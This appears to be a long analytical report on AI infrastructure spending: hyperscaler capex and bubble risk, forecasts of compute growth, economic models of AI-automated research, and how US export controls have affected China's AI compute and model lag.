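TrendForce, a research firm that follows the electronics supply chain, expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It has raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. Its customers include component makers, which welcome forecasts of rising orders.

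Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their available cash. Goldman Sachs expects the companies' debt to grow by another $400 billion that year. Investment banks earn fees when companies issue bonds and shares, so they gain if this spending happens, though their clients lose money if it goes badly.

*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an equity analyst's more cautious forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That total is hard to reconcile with the other forecasts. The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so if the forecast starts that year, it leaves only about $535 billion a year for 2027 and 2028. Either the analyst expects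 spending to fall sharply or defines capex more narrowly.

To meet the revenue condition, TrendForce's forecast spending of $957 billion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027 would have to bring in roughly $0.9–1.1 trillion a year of additional revenue once all the equipment was running. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud would add only about $625 billion over two years if they kept growing at today's pace of 56% a year. Amazon projects that AWS will grow by just over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Advertising, Oracle and the Chinese companies could make up some of the difference.

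### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI forecasts that its data-centre capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. It spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, so each gigawatt cost roughly $13 billion a year. Its expected $50 billion bill for 2026 works out to a similar price if it ends the year with 5–6 gigawatts, as some outsiders forecast. At that price, 12 gigawatts would cost about $155 billion a year, three times OpenAI's present revenue.

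OpenAI has already scaled back its long-term plans once. In November 2025 Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but by February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. At $13 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would pay for growth to about 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and almost no growth after that. The same money would buy more computing as newer chips do more work per gigawatt.

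Epoch AI sees another limit on the laboratories' growth, which is the size of the world's supply of AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 20% of it at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require world capex to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

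### How losses could spread

Cloud companies build data centres partly because customers have signed long contracts. At the end of September, Microsoft had $677 billion of signed commercial business it had not yet delivered, and Google Cloud had $561 billion. A contract protects the cloud company only while the customer can pay. If a large AI laboratory ran out of money, its suppliers would need to find other customers for their expensive hardware, probably at lower prices.

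Companies and investors can form a long chain in which each depends on another's payments. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so a competitor's income now depends on Anthropic's sales. Meta's outside partners will own 80% of its new projects in Louisiana and Texas and depend on the rent Meta pays. Investors in such projects often borrow from *private credit* funds, which lend money from insurers, pension funds and others without going through a bank. These loans spread the risk but make it harder for regulators to see who would bear the losses.

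Suppliers also fund their own customers. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that then buys $10 billion of its chips, the chip company books the full sale even though no user has paid for any AI. Such deals can still succeed if the laboratory uses the chips to win paying customers, but until then the supplier's sales overstate demand. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that these circular deals may concentrate the market further.

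Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and this circular relationship can affect Amazon's profits. Amazon (2026) recorded pre-tax gains of $53.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. These gains were almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. If Anthropic's prospects collapsed, both the value of Amazon's investment and its cloud sales would fall.

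In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked stretched, especially for AI companies, and that a sharp correction had become more likely. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said that month that a bust like the dot-com crash was possible but less likely to damage the whole financial system, because companies weren't paying for the boom with debt. The hyperscalers' heavy borrowing in 2026 has weakened that reassurance. But most of them still have large profits and strong credit, so their lenders face much less risk than OpenAI's shareholders.

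### Is it a bubble?

People who call the boom a bubble can point to OpenAI's losses and stalled revenue, suppliers that fund their own customers, and signs that future orders are weakening. Microsoft's new commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier and its backlog stopped growing during the quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence because a few huge contracts can dominate bookings, and the backlog was still 73% larger than a year earlier.

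Even careful managers may also overbuild. A company that fears losing its main business to AI may invest despite a poor expected return, because falling behind could cost it more. Each company's decision can make sense by itself while the industry builds more capacity than customers will pay for.

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are using the capacity and paying for it. Amazon told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending wouldn't let it meet all of this year's demand (Boston 25 News, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Microsoft's finance chief also said that demand still exceeded supply (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Both companies have an interest in reporting strong demand, but the rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 supports their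 claims.

Cloud profits support them too. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year, and Google Cloud's from 24% to 36%. These margins already include depreciation on hardware in use, but not on equipment that isn't yet in service. They would also be lower if chips wore out or became obsolete sooner than accountants assume.

Earlier booms show that investors can lose money even when demand is real. In the 1840s British investors put large sums into railways. Share prices then fell by more than half, but the trains kept running. In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed, and many went bankrupt after 2000. Lucent, which had lent its customers money to buy its equipment, lost heavily. Internet companies later made good use of the cheap fibre.

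Most of the new fibre laid during the telecoms boom was unused when the crash came, whereas AI companies are short of chips. This makes a similar glut less likely in the near term, though some of today's demand depends on laboratories that sell their services at a loss. But most AI chips don't last for decades as fibre and railways do, so investors who build too much AI capacity have less time to wait for demand to catch up.

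The evidence from 2026 suggests that demand is strong and that the build-out depends on it growing stronger still. The hyperscalers could probably fund capex near its present level with their own cash and modest borrowing. Raising it another 60% in 2027 would require bond and share buyers to keep trusting them, and the October results show that this trust is limited.

### What a crash would change

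A crash would hurt OpenAI and other loss-making developers most, because they need new money to pay their computing bills. Some would have to cut research, merge with larger companies or close. Hyperscalers would cancel projects they had not started, and chipmakers would delay new factories. Because lead times are long, the full effect on supply might take years to appear.

If spending on chips fell, the existing chips would keep working. Epoch AI notes that the world's stock of compute can keep growing for years even if capex is flat or reduced. For example, the world might have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 33 million of them sold that year. If spending on chips then halved in 2027, and a dollar bought 30–49% more computing speed than in 2026, sales would still add 21–25 million. The stock would grow by 40–47% that year instead of more than doubling.

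Bankrupt owners of AI hardware would have to sell it or rent it out cheaply, so a well-funded laboratory or government could afford more compute than before even while total investment fell. Published methods, open-weight models, and most data-centre buildings and grid connections would survive a slump in investment. But chips bought in 2026 would be old by 2031, so a long slump would eventually shrink the supply of useful compute.

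## Models of the 2030s: slowdown or self-reinforcing growth

If investment in chips slowed, developers would have less new compute for training and experiments. How much this would slow AI progress depends on where better methods come from. If they come mainly from large experiments, methods would improve more slowly as compute growth slowed. If AI systems could do the research themselves with few extra chips, progress might speed up even while spending levelled off. Economists have modelled both cases.

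### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the first case from two assumptions. One is that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute:

**Y = F(A × C)**

Y is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. F can be any smooth function. The other assumption is that the pace at which methods improve depends on the compute available for experiments, E, and on how advanced the methods already are:

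**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Researchers don't appear in the equation, because the model assumes that compute is what limits research. The result follows in four steps:

1. Divide the second equation by A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β.
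2. That growth rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Efficiency therefore settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of experimental compute.
3. If developers always split research compute between experiments and final training in the same proportions, both parts grow as fast as the total. Effective compute then grows at 1 + λ/β times that rate.
4. If 1% more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

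**growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.**

These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving the growth rate of something that quadruples every year makes it double every year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The multiplier is then about 0.89, so horizons and compute should grow at similar rates, as OpenAI's did from 2018 to 2025.

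The forecast assumes that γ stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Methods are fixed within each family, so if γ is constant, log horizon should rise linearly with log compute, with the same slope in both families. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted the 30 data points with an R² of 0.906. The larger Llama models had trained on no more data than the smaller ones, which wastes compute. Correcting for this with the Hoffmann formula raised the R² to 0.949.

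This is decent support from a small sample. The line flattens slightly for the largest models, and a curve with diminishing returns fits better (R² of 0.972).

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast has models reaching a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because 80% horizons are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth to one month happens during the slow period.

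If human researchers also contribute, and OpenAI keeps hiring at its past rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%. Allowing for diminishing returns changes the result more. With the curve instead of the straight line, one-week tasks arrive seven years late rather than two.

The predicted dates already look too late. If time horizons double every seven months and reach one month in 2029, they should reach one working week between late 2027 and late 2028. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a week in September 2026. In this model, the reported doubling time of 3.6 months would require research compute to grow about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's total compute only quadrupled in 2025. METR's new tasks may account for part of the gap. Otherwise, something besides compute has sped up progress, such as reinforcement learning or AI's own help with research.

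### When spending stops rising

Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates how far compute growth could fall. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The Abilene site planned for 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips, with about 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 system. That is an increase of 3.55 times a year. Improvements in price-performance account for about 1.4 times a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

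On that path, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks $770 billion will be unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops rising, compute will grow only as fast as price-performance improves. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

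The figures for this decade have held up well. Colossus 2 is somewhat larger than the system Nesov expected at Abilene. A $140 billion system would cost less than Amazon's 2026 capex, while $770 billion is more than the four big hyperscalers together plan to spend this year.

A commenter on the essay expects compute to grow about 1.56 times a year after the slowdown, because factories would keep increasing chip output 1.3 times a year and chips would get 1.2 times better each year. They also expect competition to reduce chip designers' profit margins. Nesov replies that eliminating those margins would be a one-time saving worth less than three of the 22 years.

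Nesov also doubts that reasoning training can make up for slower growth. In one set of experiments, models with reasoning training did better when given only a few attempts at each problem, but versions without it overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. However, the experiments used short training runs, and the week-long tasks of 2026 make a low limit on what such training can add less plausible.

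An earlier forecast put a spending limit at about the same time. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a CNAS report (Scharre, 2024), projected from trends at the time that the final training run of a frontier model would cost $3.6 billion in 2027, $50 billion in 2030 and $600 billion in 2033. Private companies could afford perhaps tens of billions a year, so they would reach their limit in the late 2020s.

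Scharre also calculated a slower path, on which the doubling time for costs starts at 9.7 months and lengthens by six weeks every year. Companies then stay within the spending limit until the mid-2030s, and if chips keep improving, a training run with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4 arrives in 2030 instead of 2028. Scharre acknowledges that the lengthening is arbitrary. Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million in 2025 falls between the roughly $390 million implied by the slower path for that year and the $660 million implied by the faster one. The assumed limit was too low for total investment, since Amazon alone now spends over $200 billion a year, but no known training run has come close to it.

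Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep doubling every 8.4 months regardless of compute. On that assumption, effective compute reaches 10 billion times GPT-4's level by 2036, even if spending slows and chips stop improving. Scharre acknowledges that efficiency gains may depend on growing compute. If they do, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, effective compute would fall far short of that figure.

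### A worked slowdown

Nesov's growth rates and the proportional rule together give a simple estimate of how much progress would slow. The natural logarithm of 3.55 is 1.27 and that of 1.4 is 0.34, so compute growth falls by a factor of about 3.8. The horizon's doubling time lengthens by the same factor, from 7 months to about 26.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Compute then grows 1.4 times a year | Compute then grows 1.56 times a year |
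|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 26 months | 20 months |
| 3.6 months (the reported recent pace) | 14 months | 10 months |

Even with a 26-month doubling time, horizons grow tenfold in about seven years. The slowdown would also take time to appear. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if companies froze both compute and hiring, it would take two or three years for improvement in methods to slow to half its previous pace, because staff would find better ways to use what they had. If so, a compute slowdown by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

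### When AI does the research

The model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes away the possibility that AI systems take over the research and quickly improve methods without more compute. Whitfill is also a co-author of the most detailed recent attempt to assess that possibility, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Despite its title, the paper avoids the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. It looks instead for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even though the number of human researchers, the supply of training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

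Automating research doesn't guarantee this. AI researchers could replace every human at a laboratory and still make slower and slower progress if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI improved. What matters is how much of each gain comes back as a further gain. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities:

**return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1**

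Above 1, growth accelerates by itself. At exactly 1 it stays constant, and below 1 it fades unless outside inputs keep growing.

The first quantity is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which combines people, experiments and the AI systems that help them. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. For the third, data from the Epoch Capabilities Index imply that a 1% rise in effective compute adds 0.065 index points. For the product to reach 1, each extra index point must raise research effort by about 15%. A 1% gain in efficiency would then add 0.065 points, which would raise research effort by 1% and eventually produce another 1% gain in efficiency.

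No one has measured the middle quantity directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Index scores had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI tools had little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The true value is probably lower, because the engineers likely overestimated their gains and because research needs more than their labour.

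A loop of this strength would still matter. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.6, so a 1% gain adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. If outside inputs kept growing and the loop kept that strength, progress would eventually be about two and a half times as fast as without feedback.

The 15% threshold is very uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. It falls to about 9% if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and to about 7% if it grows tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. But these higher rates don't fit the rest of the calculation well. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, tenfold efficiency gains would raise the index by about 25 points a year and threefold gains by about 18, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI measures.

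The threshold may also be too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is more than tripling each year, each unit of effort produces less, and the loop is weaker than calculated.

Cunningham and Whitfill (METR, 2026) call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year in which AI tools improved greatly, so the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones.

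### The laboratories' own measures

Developers now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff went from writing code by hand, to copying short passages from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. Code output per person has risen about eightfold.

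Measures closer to actual progress show smaller gains. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code and feel four times as productive, but METR estimates that the company's capability index has risen only 1.9 times as fast as before. Agents can write more tests, comments and minor tools without improving the next model much. Technical workers in a broader METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

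Anthropic has also compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This matters more than the volume of code, because research judgement is one of the skills that AI has seemed to lack. However, the comparison covers only single decisions, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. On other tests, models beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

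*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches clears them quickly, then contributes little until someone builds a taller one. The result of METR's NanoGPT test fits this model, as the best agent improved on the volunteers' record by only about 1.5%.

If AI can improve only part of the training process, progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, total compute would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the acceleration could be confined to coding, mathematics and other tasks with easily checked answers. AI might then improve its own training methods very quickly while most other work changed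 slowly.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, and when it is high, more of one can make up for less of the other.

Suppose AI makes research labour 100 times as plentiful but experimental compute stays the same. With a labour weight of 0.67, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite, research output would change as follows.

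| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | none |
| 1 | 22-fold |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 67-fold |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from AI laboratories to estimate how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. In their baseline model, the two substitute easily, but when they assumed that experiments must grow with frontier models, the estimate fell to about zero. An acceleration driven by AI labour alone is possible under the first result but largely ruled out under the second. They note that their data on research compute and wages are limited, so the choice between the two results depends mostly on whether useful experiments have to be large.

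There is some evidence that better methods help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that better methods have raised efficiency about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times a year in small models. If all methods helped only in large training runs, even a very capable automated laboratory would have to wait for bigger computers before its discoveries were of much use. Laboratories also choose to devote much of their compute to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

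However, the historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers expected to have far more compute every year, so they had good reason to seek methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would look harder for methods that suit the hardware they had, though past data can't show how many such methods exist.

In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI's director and its head of data, say they expect progress in methods to depend closely on large experiments. In their view, if compute growth fell to a tenth of its current rate, so would progress in methods. They add that if this assumption is wrong, automated researchers could transform the world within a year, which makes it one of the most consequential assumptions in these forecasts.

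AI systems that do research need chips to run, even if the research involves few experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this use of compute but leaves out training and experiments. It can therefore help explain when AI labour would replace human labour, but not whether a laboratory staffed by AI researchers would then run short of compute for experiments.

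Laboratories could settle much of the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and using AI agents in place of people to make the test cheaper. They also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### Growth that pays for more compute

AI could also relieve a compute shortage by making the economy richer and so able to invest more in compute. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic simulation, includes this loop. It calculates the level of investment, rather than taking it as an input from the user, by weighing the consumption people give up today against everything the extra compute would add later.

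If AI can eventually do most work, the later gains are large enough to justify enormous spending now. Epoch AI reports that the optimal investment today in the model is $25 trillion, about 34 times what the four big hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Epoch AI calls this result dubious because nobody knows the returns well enough to make such a bet. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024. The model also doesn't explicitly include delays in building factories and power plants.

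Edelman mainly objects to how *GATE* treats investors. In the podcast with Sevilla, Edelman suggests that investors will put in roughly ten times what AI currently earns. This crude rule comes much closer than *GATE* to what has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and the hyperscalers' planned capex for the year is about seven times that. *GATE* is more useful for showing what would be worth spending if full automation were certain than for predicting what investors will spend.

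Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops of this kind to their model. A research loop and an economic loop could together sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. But the economic loop would be slower, and its weakest part is AI's effect on output. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Growth that small would pay for few extra chips, so for now the build-out depends on AI companies' own revenue and investors' expectations.

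Sevilla and Edelman expect much larger effects in the 2030s. They think AI will be able to do all cognitive work as cheaply as people by 2034 or 2035, though one of them gives a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They estimate that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that a remote worker could do. Sevilla thinks automating those tasks over a decade could raise economic growth to about 10% a year, but that 30% growth would require robots for physical work. Edelman is less sure that the need for robots would hold growth back, because AI might quickly find ways to make them cheaper.

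### What each assumption implies for 2030, 2035 and 2040

The table compares the main assumptions at the same dates. "Sourced" marks a figure or judgement from the named work, and "arithmetic" marks a calculation from the stated rates. The time-horizon calculations start from a horizon of one working week in September 2026 and run to the end of each year. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within 70 months, which economists call growth to infinity in finite time. No real system could do this, so some limit would have to break the pattern before then.

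The compute forecasts for 2030 differ by only about a factor of three, but by 2040 the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The longest task horizons have little practical meaning, because no single person works on a task for centuries.

| Assumption | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest training run, in FLOP** | | | |
| Compute doubles every 7 months, as in Scharre's straight projection | 2.8 × 10²⁹ (sourced) | 1 × 10³² (arithmetic) | 4 × 10³⁴ (arithmetic) |
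| 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028, then 1.4 times a year, as in *Slowdown After 2028* | 1 × 10²⁹ (arithmetic) | 5 × 10²⁹ (arithmetic) | 3 × 10³⁰ (arithmetic) |
| The same, but 1.56 times a year after 2028 | 1 × 10²⁹ (arithmetic) | 1 × 10³⁰ (arithmetic) | 1 × 10³¹ (arithmetic) |
| **Time horizon at 50% success** | | | |
| Whitfill and colleagues, from OpenAI's 2025 spending plans | under a month (sourced) | over a month, a level reached in 2033 (sourced) | no figure |
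| Doubles every 7 months throughout | 3 years (arithmetic) | 1,300 years (arithmetic) | no practical meaning |
| Doubles every 7 months to the end of 2028, then every 26 | 7 months (arithmetic) | 3 years (arithmetic) | 14 years (arithmetic) |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 150 years (arithmetic) | infinite from 2032 (arithmetic) | infinite (arithmetic) |
| **Wider effects** | | | |
| Scaling continues and automation spreads, as Sevilla and Edelman expect | a run of 10²⁹ FLOP; AI can write nearly all code (sourced) | AI can do all cognitive work; growth of about 10% a year (sourced) | too uncertain to forecast (sourced) |

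## Export controls on China as a test of how much compute matters

If compute drives AI progress, a country that can't get enough of it should fall behind. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, where skilled developers have kept building models. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much compute matters, but the results are hard to interpret because the US government kept changing the rules, many chips reached China anyway, and nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

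### Four years of changing rules

According to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs export controls, the first broad rule came out on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The bureau tightened it a year later and again in December 2024.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set allocations for many countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration announced before that deadline that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so the rule probably had little effect on Chinese developers.

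Rules for particular chips mattered more. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the limits. By April 2025, when the US government began to require licences for it, China had imported H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The administration reversed its decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025), but China then restricted H20 imports.

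In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts this chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. The bureau began reviewing applications case by case in January. The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen anyone who wants remote access to the chips.

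Few H200s reached the mainland. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), China admitted the first ones in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Beijing has therefore caused part of the shortage itself since mid-2025.

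In mid-November 2026 a new US rule targeted chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. It exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use.

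National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected the rule to take effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule can't have affected any Chinese model yet. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that its regulations didn't cover computing services, and had backed a bill in Congress to extend its powers.

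### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's 10% share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 comes to about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, though it could be as high as 6%.

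Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had large stocks of both, some smuggled, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the rest in 2026. It will then rely much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce.

By 2028 Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide, and get about 9 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte as Huawei does. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, Nvidia would therefore produce about 100 times as much computing power, and Huawei's share of the two companies' output would fall to around 1%.

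Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the gap at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. That was 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November, or about 5% using the later, higher estimate for Colossus 2. Horinger has almost 14% of Colossus 2's power, so it needs about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same rated speed.

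The largest site in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size two years later. It is projected to have 141,000 in early 2028, which would put it at least three years behind the world's largest site. But it is large enough to train strong models. If its chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months.

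These comparisons probably overstate the capability of China's hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that H100-equivalents ignore software as well as memory. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

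- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Epoch AI added up the alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for claims that may be false, and scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The central result is 530,000.
- **Chips on sale inside China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The central result is 700,000.

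Two alleged schemes account for about nine tenths of the computing power in the list of cases. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro who have been charged by US prosecutors. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. If either allegation is wrong, the first method would give a much lower figure.

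Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000, though Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. C4ADS (2026) studied Chinese procurement records and identified universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips inside larger contracts. This confirms that the trade reaches such institutions as well as companies, but it doesn't help much in estimating the total.

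*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that cloud providers don't publish how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad or, as far as its author knows, give the figure to the US government. There was no limit on how much one customer could rent, even of Nvidia's newest chips. Chinese developers may therefore have had considerably more compute than the 7 to 1 ratio implies.

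### How far Chinese models trail

Despite this shortage, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China's AI models at parity with those of the G7 and its partners, but the G7 side dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Most measurements still show China's models lagging by a short time.

| Evaluator | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
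| US government testing centre, April 2026 | DeepSeek's newest model and leading American systems | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |

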